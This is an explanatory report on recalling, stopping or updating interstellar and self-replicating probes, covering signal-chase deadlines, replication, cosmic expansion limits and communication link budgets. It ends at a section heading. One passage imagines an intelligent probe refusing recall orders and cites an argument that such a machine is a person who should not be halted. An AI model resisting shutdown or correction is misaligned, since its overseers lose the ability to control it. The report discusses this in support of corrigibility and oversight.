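# Recalling and correcting interstellar probes after launch

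## What it means to recall a probe

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed craft that travels to another star or galaxy. No one has yet launched one toward a chosen star, so everything known about controlling such craft comes from physics, experience with spacecraft inside the solar system, and designs on paper. Many of those designs cruise at between 1 and 10 percent of the speed of light, so they would take between 44 and 440 years to reach even Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, 4.4 light-years away. In that time the people who launched the probe, or their successors, may find a fault in its software, learn something troubling about its destination, or come to think the mission was a mistake. They cannot send anyone to repair the probe, but they can send a radio or laser signal, which moves at the speed of light and so gains on any probe.

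A recall is any order sent after launch to stop, disable or turn back a probe. It rarely involves bringing the craft physically home. "Home" means the civilization or institution that launched the probe and claims the right to command it.

Mission control routinely sends new commands to spacecraft inside the solar system after launch. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, note that a probe may put itself into a safe mode when navigation fails, and a Mars rover may stop or back away from an obstacle, but when something new turns up the machine waits for mission control. Waiting is impractical at Alpha Centauri, because a question and its answer take almost nine years to cross. A probe there has to handle faults, course corrections and a complicated arrival in a double-star system by itself. People on Earth can no longer steer it but can still send corrections,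 and the probe will keep making decisions while each one is on its way.

How much there is to correct in a probe depends on how much freedom its designers gave it. Hein and Baxter's simplest type, the Explorer, follows a defined science program in a system astronomers have already surveyed. Their Philosopher devises its own research and may build copies of itself, and their Founder sets up habitats and perhaps alters whole planets. A bad fault in an Explorer wastes a mission, while one in a Founder could ruin a planet before the first images reach Earth.

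### Four orders

Return is the order people usually picture, and it is the hardest to carry out. A craft in space keeps its speed when its engine stops, so turning round means shedding the entire cruising speed and then building it up again in the opposite direction. The astronomer Frank Drake, in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, guessed that a probe able to land and mine would weigh hundreds of tons at the very least. At a tenth of light speed a 300-tonne craft carries about 1.4 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, a little more than the United States used in a year by Drake's reckoning. (Drake's own figure for the probe, 10²¹ joules, would fit a craft of about 2,000 tonnes.)

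The fuel required makes turning back in mid-flight even harder. A rocket's fueled mass divided by its empty mass must equal e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change of speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Suppose a probe carries enough fuel to brake once, at its target, and that this takes a ratio of 3, or two tonnes of fuel for each tonne of craft. Stopping in mid-flight, accelerating back and braking at home takes three such changes of speed, so the ratio becomes 3³ = 27, and each tonne of craft needs 26 tonnes of fuel. A designer is unlikely to include that much fuel just in case the probe is recalled. A probe with fuel for one braking could stop between the stars, but it would then be stranded. It does better to fly on, brake at its target as planned, and refuel from local material if it has the equipment. For most designs, then, recalling a probe means having it return after it has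 arrived.

A light-sail flyby craft cannot do even that. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, discusses one such concept, Breakthrough Starshot, alongside older ideas for messenger probes. In Starshot, a laser near Earth pushes swarms of tiny sails past nearby stars. The sails have no engines, and the beam can only push them farther away, so no order can turn them round. Recalling a sail therefore means ordering it to switch off its transmitter, or to change what it photographs and when it reports, provided that it carries a working receiver and some rewritable memory.

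Shutting down a probe takes almost no energy. The probe needs a receiver that is on when the signal passes, and a switch that its own faulty software cannot override. But a 300-tonne craft shut down at a tenth of light speed keeps moving, with the energy of some 30,000 megatons of explosive. It can no longer steer and will not brake at its target, so its senders may prefer to let it arrive first. They also need to be sure of their decision, because if the receiver shuts off with everything else, the probe cannot receive a second order. The switch also has to be inside the probe. The space engineer Alex Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, discusses kill switches that deny machines their central supplies, and rules them out for interstellar probes, which presumably supply themselves from whatever they find.

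The third order, to stop replicating, applies only to a self-replicating probe, which builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to further stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could copy itself. The order is physically easy to carry out, since the probe only has to stop building copies and may go on exploring. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes such a probe as a collection of machines that includes robots that explore and gather material, a slow assembler, and a large factory that the assembler's parts go into. The order has to reach the assembler and the factory, but the robots can carry on until they run out of fuel.

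An order to stop replicating cannot undo a launch, so offspring that have already left each need their own message. The time between a probe's arrival and the departure of its first copies therefore matters a great deal. Barlow allows 1,000 years, which would give the senders time to read the early reports and consider them. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects replication to take a few years at most, in which case the copies may be gone before the senders even learn that the parent arrived. Shutdown and an end to replication are the two stop orders, which are recalls that can only make a probe do less.

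An update changes a probe's software, instructions or goals. In principle it can do the work of all the other orders, but it also places the most demands on the design. The probe needs a link that carries enough data, memory it can rewrite, and some way to test the new version before running it. Barlow wants updates but worries that radio may lack the bandwidth, and that machines open to updates are also more open to mutations and viruses. Ellery instead proposes keeping replicators safe by making the control system read-only, so that the probe cannot learn or depart from its program. That may well prevent drift, but it also makes every mistake by the designers permanent, and home could at most order the probe to stop.

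### Why copying raises the stakes

A self-replicating probe copies its faults into each of its offspring, while a fault in an ordinary probe affects only that probe. A generation is one cycle in which a probe arrives, builds copies and sends them to the next stars. Ellery calculates that if every probe makes two offspring, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, enough to fill the galaxy. The same formula gives 363 probes after five generations and about 89,000 after ten. Each generation that passes before a correction roughly triples the number of probes to correct.

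The worry about losing control of self-replicating probes grew out of an argument about aliens. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization with self-replicating machines of about human intelligence could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years (Universe Today reprints the passage in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*). Since no such machines are here, he concluded that no such civilization exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build them, because a mutated probe might turn on its makers or multiply without limit. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts their scenario at about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, though Centauri Dreams points out that this assumes much faster replication than Tipler did. Tipler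 had already conceded the danger, and Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, agrees with his answer that engineers can build in checks that keep any faulty copy from ever working. One such check might be a checksum, a number computed from the data that reveals any change. Wiley adds that filling the galaxy takes only about 10¹¹ replications, whereas a human body goes through some 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a malignancy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still treats Sagan and Newman's warning as an important objection, and its own hypothesis does not rely on unconstrained replication.

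Wiley's comparison seems fairly persuasive about copying errors, if engineers can match the reliability of cells, but it doesn't address mistakes in the original design. A checksum only rejects copies that differ from their parent, so every new probe can inherit a design mistake, or a purpose that the home civilization has since given up. Counters have the same limitation. Ellery proposes a tail of blank memory cells that loses one cell at each copying, so that a line of probes ends after a planned number of generations. This has the real advantage of needing no message from home, but it also can't respond to new information. It isn't foolproof either, because Ellery found that the mechanism living cells use to count their divisions is vulnerable to cancerous runaway. In the editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery concedes that the protection needs several layers and that engineers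 have yet to explore them. Recall would be one such layer, and the only one discussed here that can deal with a probe working exactly as its builders intended.

Mutation can also damage the recall mechanism. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) consider probes that mutate into predators of other probes. They suggest that a kill code might no longer disable these mutants at once but could still make them die off faster, which may or may not be enough to stop them while they continue to replicate.

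### Autonomous and directed probes

Much of the writing on self-replicating probes describes them as operating on their own after launch. Ellery calls full autonomy essential for interstellar flight, and Wiley stresses that the mission can continue even if the society behind it dies. This independence is useful for exploration, but it makes the probes hard to control because the mission can continue without its makers' consent.

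Barlow proposes instead a fleet that Earth continues to direct. Earth first sends probes at 1 percent of light speed to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years. They arrive 400 to 2,000 years after the start and stay in radio contact, reporting their findings and receiving changes of strategy. After about a thousand years of construction, each of these Level 1 "colonies" (no humans need live there) sends 1,000 to 10,000 new probes up to 100 light-years away. Later levels do the same with fewer probes each. A colony at Level n reports to its parent at Level n−1 and takes updated instructions from it, forming a relay tree through which Earth retains authority. Barlow would have a probe that finds complex life report and await instructions, either at once or after building a factory and exploring the system. Barlow also suggests deeply embedded limits on the number of copies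 and generations, and a rule for what the colonies do if Earth stops answering. Exploring the galaxy this way takes around ten million years.

The scheme is plausible because signals travel much faster than probes. One of Barlow's probes takes 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years, while a message takes 100. Earth can therefore meaningfully direct probes that are nearby, but its control weakens with distance. A report from 50,000 light-years away and the reply to it take 100,000 years in total, during which the fleet goes through nine generations at about 11,000 years each. Distance is less of a problem for Barlow's rule for living planets, because a probe does little harm while it waits for permission.

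Barlow and Wiley also disagree about how intelligent the probe should be, which may matter more for recall than radio does. Barlow thinks the work needs great skill within narrow limits but not human-level judgment overall, and that designers might want to cap a probe's intelligence even if they could go further. Wiley wants a mind that matches or surpasses a human one and can recognize when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. Wiley argues that if we cannot imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer on the galaxy, we should not expect it of such probes. Even if that is right, brilliant and wise explorers might well refuse an order to turn round. Its senders would need such a probe to have corrigibility, a disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting, evading or manipulating those who order it, and theorists have found this hard to specify.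 Tipler objected to Sagan's wish to halt such machines at all, arguing in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that an intelligent machine is a person.

### What a recall needs

For a recall to work, five things have to hold together:

1. The order arrives in time, before the probe does whatever home wants to prevent.
2. The probe hears it, and so does every copy that has the same fault.
3. The order comes from someone entitled to give it, which may be a hard question centuries after launch.
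4. The probe recognizes the order as genuine and can tell it from a forgery.
5. The probe obeys, which takes working hardware and, in an intelligent machine, corrigibility.

The order fails if any one condition fails, so small doubts add up. If each condition has an independent 99 percent chance of holding for a given probe, the order succeeds about 95 percent of the time. The senders might accept those odds for one craft on its way to Alpha Centauri. In a fleet of a million self-replicating probes, however, about 49,000 would keep running, and at two offspring each they would replace the lost probes within three generations.

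## When a signal can overtake a probe

A signal always gains on a probe that flies at a steady speed, but it may arrive too late to help. Mission controllers can't send an order until they learn that something is wrong, and that news must first travel back from the probe. The formulas and figures below are original calculations unless a source is cited. They assume that the probe flies straight and that its receiver can pick up the signal, which is a separate problem.

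### The chase

Suppose a probe leaves home at a constant speed v, and home sends an order T years later. Let t be the number of years between the launch and the moment the order reaches the probe. By then the probe has flown a distance vt. The signal has flown for only t − T years, but at the speed of light c, so it has covered c(t − T). The order arrives when these distances are equal:

vt = c(t − T), and therefore t = T/(1 − v/c).

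At that moment the probe is vT/(1 − v/c) from home. Less time has passed on board, because a clock on a fast probe runs slower than clocks at home by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). Multiplying t by that factor gives the time elapsed on board:

T × √((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)).

This is how long the probe's faulty software has been running when the order comes in. For an order sent ten years after launch, the results are:

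| Probe speed | Order arrives, in years after launch | Distance from home | Years elapsed on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 10.1 | 0.1 light-years | 10.1 |
| 0.2c | 12.5 | 2.5 light-years | 12.2 |
| 0.5c | 20 | 10 light-years | 17.3 |
| 0.99c | 1,000 | 990 light-years | 141 |

These figures are proportional to the delay, so an order sent after one year needs a tenth of the time. At the speeds most designers have in mind, up to a tenth of light speed, the signal's travel time adds little to the delay. Near light speed it adds a great deal, because the signal gains on a probe at 0.99c by only 1 percent of light speed, and on one at 0.999c by 0.1 percent.

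The factor that gives the time on board also stretches the message. A probe receding at 0.99c takes 14 hours of on-board time to receive a transmission that took an hour to send, and the signal arrives at a fourteenth of its original frequency, so the receiver has to allow for that. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) works out this kind of distortion for spacecraft that speed up and slow down, where the stretching changes during the flight.

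### The last moment to send

Often the order has to arrive before the probe does, for example because the probe would start building copies or disturb a living planet. A probe needs d/v years to reach a target at distance d, and a signal needs d/c years. Home can therefore wait no longer than

T = d/v − d/c

after the launch. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 4.24 light-years away. At 0.2c the flight takes 21.2 years and the signal 4.2, which leaves home 17 years to change its mind. An order to fly past the star instead of stopping has to arrive sooner, before the probe starts to brake.

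In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives a more general form of this rule for two ships. A faster ship that leaves later still arrives first if the delay is shorter than L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂), where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the slower and faster ships. Sandberg uses the rule to show when a civilization should delay a launch until it has better engines. Over a billion light-years, gaining a billionth of light speed justifies a year's wait. If a light signal replaces the faster ship, the rule gives the deadline for recalling a probe. For a probe that flies a billionth slower than light, the senders have about one year after launch to call off a journey of a billion years.

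The rule also applies to corrections too large to send by radio. Barlow suggests carrying software updates between settled systems in small, fast craft that travel at 0.1c. Such a craft could leave up to 9,000 years after a 0.01c probe bound for a star 100 light-years away and still arrive first, compared with up to 9,900 years for a signal.

Whatever the distance, controllers at home can wait for a fraction 1 − v/c of the flight time and still get a signal to the probe by the time it arrives. That fraction is 99 percent at 0.01c, 80 percent at 0.2c, 50 percent at 0.5c and 1 percent at 0.99c. A faster probe leaves them less time to decide, both because the flight is shorter and because they can use a smaller share of it.

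### Learning of the fault

So far home has known when to act, but usually it must first hear from the probe. Suppose a fault appears in flight year t, when the probe is vt from home. A report sent at once arrives in year t(1 + v/c). If home replies in the same instant, that year becomes the T of the chase formula, and the correction reaches the probe in year

t(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c).

A probe travelling at 0.2c that develops a fault in year 10 is 2 light-years from home. Its report arrives in year 12, and an immediate reply reaches the probe in year 15, at 3 light-years. For a fault in the same year, the correction arrives in year 30 at 0.5c and in year 1,990 at 0.99c. The ratio of correction time to fault time is the same on the probe's own clock, because it runs at a constant fraction of the rate at home. At 0.99c, the fault appears after 1.4 years on board and the correction arrives after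 281 years.

Nobody decides instantly, of course. Each year of deliberation at home puts off the correction by 1/(1 − v/c) years, which is 15 months at 0.2c, two years at 0.5c and a century at 0.99c. A five-year inquiry into the year-10 fault at 0.2c would delay the correction from year 15 to just after year 21, and by then a probe bound for Proxima Centauri would have arrived. These are the deadlines for that flight if nobody deliberates at all:

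| Probe speed | Length of flight to Proxima Centauri | Last moment to send an order | Latest fault home can correct before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 424 years | year 420 | year 416 |
| 0.2c | 21.2 years | year 17.0 | year 14.1 |
| 0.5c | 8.5 years | year 4.2 | year 2.8 |
| 0.99c | 4.3 years | day 16 | day 8 |

The last column assumes that the probe detects its own fault and reports it accurately. A fault that also disables the transmitter shows up only as a missing report, and one that the probe classifies as normal behavior may not be discovered until it has done some damage.

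Once the probe has stopped at its target, the distance no longer grows, and sending a question and receiving the answer takes 2d/c. Messerschmitt and colleagues call this delay the query-response latency and conclude that, for a fast craft, it severely limits remote control except shortly after launch or before landing. People at home can respond to slow developments, but even at the nearest star, anything that unfolds within months is over before they hear of it. Partly because of this delay, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending along a local overseer, a separate system that can stop or correct the probe.

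### Probes that keep accelerating

The claim that a signal always gains on a probe has an exception. If the engine never stops, the probe's speed creeps ever closer to that of light, and a signal sent too late never closes the gap. Gibbs (1996) gives the distance covered after t years of constant acceleration a as

d = (c²/a)(√(1 + (at/c)²) − 1).

For large t this approaches ct − c²/a, so the probe's distance behind a light pulse that left with it approaches c²/a. A pulse that leaves home more than c/a after the launch is farther behind the first pulse than that, so it never catches the probe. At 1 g, the acceleration of gravity at Earth's surface, c/a is about 0.97 years. An order sent after 0.9 years would reach the probe almost seven years after launch, but one sent after a full year would never reach it. *Insights into the Evolution of Horizons from Non-Orthogonal Temporal Coordinates*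 (2007) gives the same distance from the passengers' point of view, in which a photon that starts c²/a or more behind the front of the rocket never reaches it.

No real probe could keep accelerating at a constant rate for long. Doria and Muñoz (2015), in *Acceleration without Horizons*, call observers who do so forever unphysical, and point out that an observer who doesn't accelerate can see any event in flat space by waiting long enough. A probe whose engine has stopped is such an observer, so every order already on its way will eventually reach it.

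Even if a probe's long burn eventually ends, home can have very little time to send a signal that reaches it before it arrives. Messerschmitt and colleagues study a mission that accelerates for the first half of the route and brakes for the second. By Gibbs's equations, a flight over distance d at acceleration a takes √(d² + 4dc²/a)/c years on home's clocks. Subtracting the signal's travel time, d/c, gives the latest sending time after launch, which never exceeds 2c/a, or 1.94 years at 1 g. Home has 1.6 years for a star 4.3 light-years away and 1.94 years for the center of the galaxy, 30,000 light-years away, even though the flight to the center takes 30,000 years at home and about 20 on board. During those 20 years, the probe receives less than two years' worth of messages from home. Messerschmitt and colleagues describe such gaps as communication blackouts, which occur when a signal has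 to travel in the same direction as the craft.

This is an extreme case because Gibbs calculates that a probe stopping at the galactic center would need 955,000 tonnes of fuel for each kilogram of payload, even with a perfect engine. The result still matters if someone finds a way to push a probe from outside, because at these speeds a longer journey no longer gives the senders more time to reconsider.

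### When the fleet keeps spreading

A self-replicating probe stops at each star for long enough to build copies, so the outer edge of the fleet moves more slowly than the probes do. Barlow gives the speed of this front as

v_e = h/(T_R + h/v) = v/(1 + vT_R/h),

where h is the length of a hop between stars, v is the speed of the probes and T_R is the time from a probe's arrival to the departure of its copies. The first form is just one hop divided by the time that a hop and the construction after it take.

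Now suppose a fault appears at the front, at distance d from home. The report needs d/c years. While the report and the reply are travelling, the front keeps moving at v_e, and the reply has to cover that extra distance too. An order sent the moment the report comes in therefore catches the outgoing front after

2d/(c − v_e)

years. Here are two fleets with a fault 1,000 light-years out. The first has Barlow's figures, and the second has faster probes that make short hops and build quickly.

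| | Barlow's fleet | Faster fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Probe speed | 0.01c | 0.5c |
| Hop length | 100 light-years | 10 light-years |
| Building time | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| Length of a generation | 11,000 years | 30 years |
| Speed of the front | 0.0091c | 0.33c |
| Order catches the front after | 2,018 years | 3,000 years |
| Generations in that time | 0.18 | 100 |
| Front's distance from home by then | 1,018 light-years | 2,000 light-years |

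The wait for the stop order is only 50% longer in the faster fleet, but more than 500 times as many generations pass during it. In Barlow's fleet, the order arrives before the faulty probe's own copies have reached their stars. In the faster fleet, the fault has by then passed through a hundred rounds of copying, and each round is another chance for a mutation to damage the receiver or the code that recognizes a stop order. The fleet runs out of new stars before the number of probes can double a hundred times. But the front has moved twice as far out, so the fleet can fill about four times the area in a thin galactic disk. The outgoing front is the worst case, because copies that head sideways or back toward home meet the order sooner.

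The number of generations that pass before the order arrives is (2d/h) × v_e/(c − v_e). Setting this equal to one gives the distance at which a correction takes exactly one generation. That distance is about 5,450 light-years for Barlow's fleet, roughly a twentieth of the galaxy's width, and 10 light-years, or a single hop, for the faster fleet.

Controllers at home may well want to meet a stricter deadline and stop a faulty probe before its first copies leave. The probe stays where it is while it builds, so a report and a reply take 2d/c years. They fit into the building time, T_R, only if d is less than cT_R/2. With Barlow's 1,000 years of construction, the reply can arrive in time at any star within 500 light-years. With ten years, it can do so only within 5 light-years, a range that includes only the Alpha Centauri system. If replication takes a few years at most, as Ellery expects, no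 star is close enough.

Designers could make the probes wait before they spread further. Suppose each probe in the faster fleet waits 2,000 years after arriving before it sends out copies, long enough for an exchange with home across 1,000 light-years. With 10-light-year hops, the front then moves at only 0.005c, slower than Barlow's. With 100-light-year hops, it moves at 0.045c, about five times as fast as Barlow's, because the probes stop less often. Long hops with long pauses therefore seem the better way to get both speed and control, provided the probes can survive the longer flights. The pause also has to grow by two years for every light-year of distance to leave time for a reply from home, so the fleet slows down as it spreads. The method also depends on each probe keeping to a schedule, which a mutated or disobedient probe might not follow.

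### The distance budget

Inside a galaxy, these delays only make orders arrive later. Between distant galaxies, space expands while the signal travels, so some orders never arrive.

Under the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), constant dark energy makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, describes the effect using comoving distance, which is how far away a galaxy is today, ignoring later expansion. A light signal that leaves now covers one light-year of comoving distance in its first year. Once the universe has doubled in scale, the signal covers only half a light-year per year, and eventually almost nothing, because lengths will double about every 12 billion years. Over all future time, it covers a total of about 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls the region within that radius the affectable universe, and nothing sent from Earth today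 can reach a galaxy outside it.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this radius, R_max, as a distance budget. Everything that takes time uses up part of the budget, namely the distance light could have covered in the meantime. Take a probe that flies to a galaxy at comoving distance R, with its speed v given as a fraction of light speed. The flight uses R/v. Each message between the new colony and home then uses R. If the budget runs out after exactly n messages, the first of them sent by the colony, then

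R/v + nR = R_max, and therefore R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn).

R₀ is the distance that the probes approach but never pass, even if they fly forever. R₁ is the greatest distance from which a new colony can still report home, and R₂ is the greatest distance from which it can report and receive an answer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the civilization's final volume within R_n is 1/(1 + vn)³, where v is the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed. Olson focuses on the colonies beyond R₁, which can never report home. They occupy more than half of the final volume at probe speeds above 0.26c, and about seven-eighths near light speed.

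Correction needs both a report and an answer, so the share that matters for recall is the one for n = 2:

1/(1 + 2v/c)³.

This comes to about 36 percent at 0.2c and 12.5 percent at 0.5c. Near light speed it falls below 4 percent, because the flight, the report and the answer each take a third of the budget, and a sphere with a third of the radius has 1/27 of the volume. These shares are high estimates because they count messages that arrive at any time before the end of the universe and assume that the fault is already visible when the colony starts up.

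Not every probe stops to found a colony. Consider one that flies on forever and keeps refreshing its speed, which Ord notes it must do because expansion robs a coasting craft of momentum. It ends up at a comoving distance of (v/c)R_max. If home sends an order after part of the budget, s, has already gone, the signal can get no farther than R_max − s. It overtakes the probe only if that is greater than the probe's final distance, which means that

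s < (1 − v/c)R_max.

As with the earlier deadline for a single target, home can use the fraction 1 − v/c of what is available, but the limit is now a distance budget instead of a flight time. The last column below converts the budget into years using Ord's figures for the expansion. Distances are in billions of light-years.

| Probe speed | Limit of the probes' travel | Farthest colony home can observe and answer | Share of final volume | Last moment to overtake a probe that never stops |
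|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 3.3 | 2.4 | 36% | 28 billion years after launch |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 4.1 | 12.5% | 12 billion years |
| 0.99c | 16.3 | 5.5 | 3.8% | 170 million years |

An order sent at the last possible moment would take infinitely long to reach the probe, and the expansion of the universe would stretch its waves until no receiver could detect them. The practical deadline must be earlier, by an amount that depends on the equipment.

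A probe that coasts after launch is easier to overtake than one that constantly renews its speed. Sandberg cites a numerical calculation by Stuart Armstrong in which a coasting probe launched at 0.5c gets 1.24 billion parsecs away (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), compared with 2.36 billion for one that renews its speed. The senders would have about 23 billion years to overtake the coasting probe, instead of 12 billion.

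### Choosing a limit before launch

Olson asks why anyone would settle a region from which colonists can never report back. A mind that cares only about its home galaxy gains nothing from colonies beyond R₁, and would presumably stop expanding there. But if each colony has its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, the expansion continues regardless of what the home civilization wants. A civilization that insists on being able to correct its probes would have to stop them sooner, at R₂.

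Sending slower probes would be a poor way to keep colonies within reach of correction. It raises the share of colonies that home can answer, but only because slower probes reach so much less. The region that home can answer also shrinks, from a radius of 5.5 billion light-years at 0.99c to 2.4 billion at 0.2c. Fast probes with a built-in instruction to go no farther than R₂ would leave home more territory it can correct than slower ones would. But they would give up about 96 percent of what they could otherwise reach, and the limit works only if every later generation keeps to it.

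Another option is to spend longer checking the design before launch. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2 percent. So if a million years of testing cut the chance of a serious mistake by even a tenth of a percentage point, the wait would probably be worthwhile. The argument is weaker when rivals are about to launch. In Sandberg's model, the group with more resources wins an open race, so the weaker group may be tempted to launch early and in secret. Sandberg also warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, and that bad ground rules set before contact ends could waste enormous resources.

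All of these limits depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that an event horizon, the boundary beyond which a signal sent now can never arrive, exists only in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. Ord sorts the alternatives by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in ΛCDM. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the limits would be much the same, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w is above −1/3, the horizon disappears and light can eventually overtake any slower probe. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms.

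Recent measurements have made the standard picture less certain. Evidence from exploding stars suggests that dark energy changes over time (Lea 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a 20-year study of galaxies, do not quite fit the standard theory either (Quanta Magazine 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). There is even a remote possibility that the expansion will one day reverse and the universe collapse, which would set a different kind of deadline (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). However, a reanalysis found that the acceleration continues today (Lea 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). The horizon depends on whether the acceleration lasts, so a change in dark energy would not necessarily remove it. The figures in billions of years are ΛCDM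 predictions and may change considerably.

### Inside a bound group

None of these cosmological limits apply to a fleet that stays within its own group of galaxies. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, 55 galaxies held together by gravity. Ord compares such a group to two weights joined by a strong spring on a stretching rubber sheet. The sheet grows, but the weights stay the same distance apart. A signal between two members therefore has a fixed distance to cover and always arrives. Home and a probe can exchange any number of messages as long as both survive. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy, more than 2 million light-years away, would take over 4 million years, and in ΛCDM the thousandth exchange would take about as long as the first.

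Contact with everything outside the Local Group eventually ends, and Ord estimates that the group will be completely isolated in about 150 billion years. Before then, home could send many corrections to the nearest galaxies. Olson uses the budget equation to calculate that home could exchange about 2,770 messages with a colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group, at 6 million light-years. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, the number falls to about 70, enough for 35 reports and a reply to each.

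## Getting the order to the probe and its copies

A signal that catches up with a probe in time may still fail, because it will be extremely faint and the probe has to detect and decode it. The best evidence on doing this comes from the two Voyager spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1977 and still commands by radio, at greater distances than anyone has commanded any other spacecraft. Estimates for interstellar distances are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

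### Voyager 1 at one light-day

On November 18, 2026, Voyager 1 became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometers, according to The Planetary Society's *Voyager 1 at one light-day*. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another 24. According to Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications*, a 70-meter antenna on Earth transmits commands with 20 kilowatts of power at about 2.1 gigahertz, and the spacecraft receives them through a 3.66-meter dish at 16 bits per second. Controllers load a new sequence of commands every four months. Once a week they also reset a "command loss" timer, which is part of a silence rule, an instruction for what the spacecraft should do if no valid message arrives for a set time.

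Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth during a data outage. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on November 14 the team learned the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data. The station in Canberra, Australia, picked up only the carrier, a plain radio wave with nothing encoded on it. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) notes that the carrier can reach Earth only if the transmitter works and the antenna still points the right way. Commands can therefore probably still reach the spacecraft, but each test takes two days to show a result.

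Contact had already failed once that autumn. The signal vanished on October 18 and 19 and came back on the 20th, before engineers had sent any commands to fix it, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. One group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had taken over automatically. Engineers have been looking for a link between the two events. Specktor (2026), in *NASA reports computer 'anomaly' on Voyager 1 following historic light-day milestone*, attributes the November fault to a glitch in the onboard computer, which would fit a similar failure in 2023 that engineers repaired from Earth by June 2024. But NASA was still diagnosing the problem on November 27, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*.

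### Aiming the beam

Alpha Centauri is about 1,600 times as far away as Voyager 1. To get an order there, home first has to aim at the place where the probe will be when the signal arrives, which is harder with a narrow beam. Gertz and Marcy (2022), in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, give the opening angle of the narrowest possible beam, in radians, as

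θ = 2λ/(πD),

where λ is the wavelength and D the diameter of the mirror or dish that sends it. At distance d the beam is θd wide. Green light from a 1-meter mirror opens by 0.066 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and makes a spot about 13 million kilometers across at Alpha Centauri. That is 0.089 AU, where one AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. The edges of the beam are fuzzy, so the width is only good to within a factor of two or so.

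A beam this narrow can easily miss its target. Alpha Centauri drifts across our sky by about 3.7 arcseconds a year. Astronomers see it where it was 4.4 years ago, and the signal takes another 4.4 years to get there, so the senders have to aim 33 arcseconds ahead of the visible star, which is about 500 times the width of the beam. A probe orbiting one of the stars at 1 AU is also well outside a beam centered on that star. The senders could widen the beam to 2 AU to cover the whole orbit, but the light would be about 500 times fainter.

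A probe in mid-flight is no easier to hit with the laser. Suppose it travels at 0.2c and has a sideways speed of 10 meters per second unknown to its senders, perhaps from a slightly uneven engine burn at launch. That is enough to carry it out of the beam and keep it out, because its distance from the planned course grows in proportion to the beam's width. Radio tolerates much larger aiming errors. The Voyager transmitter's beam would be about 360 AU wide at Alpha Centauri, about 4,000 times as wide as the laser's, but the same power would be spread over 16 million times the area.

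### How much arrives

The received power, at best, is

P_r = P_t × A_t × A_r/(λ²d²),

where P_t is the transmitted power and A_t and A_r are the areas of the sending and receiving dishes. The d² is the inverse-square law: at twice the distance the beam is twice as wide and twice as high, and the probe collects a quarter as much. If both dishes have the same diameter D, the received power grows with D⁴, as Gertz and Marcy stress, so doubling the size of both makes up for a distance four times as great.

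The Voyager link would be impractically slow at Alpha Centauri. The signal would be 2.6 million times weaker, so at the same energy per bit the rate would drop from 16 bits per second to one bit every 1.9 days. This assumes that today's link has no spare margin. It probably has some, but even ten times that rate would be only about five bits a day.

A laser does better. With a 1-meter mirror at each end, a 10-kilojoule flash of green light contains about 2.5 × 10²² photons. The formula gives the fraction that reaches the probe's detector as 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, or about 36 photons, before any losses in the optics. But from the probe, the Sun is almost directly behind the laser, and it sends about 15 billion visible photons per second into the same mirror. If the flash lasts only a billionth of a second, about 15 solar photons arrive with it, and a filter that passes a one-nanometer band of wavelengths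 removes nearly all of them. Laser-fusion laboratories already fire far more energetic pulses, though not once a second for hours.

### Why a stop order is easier to send than an update

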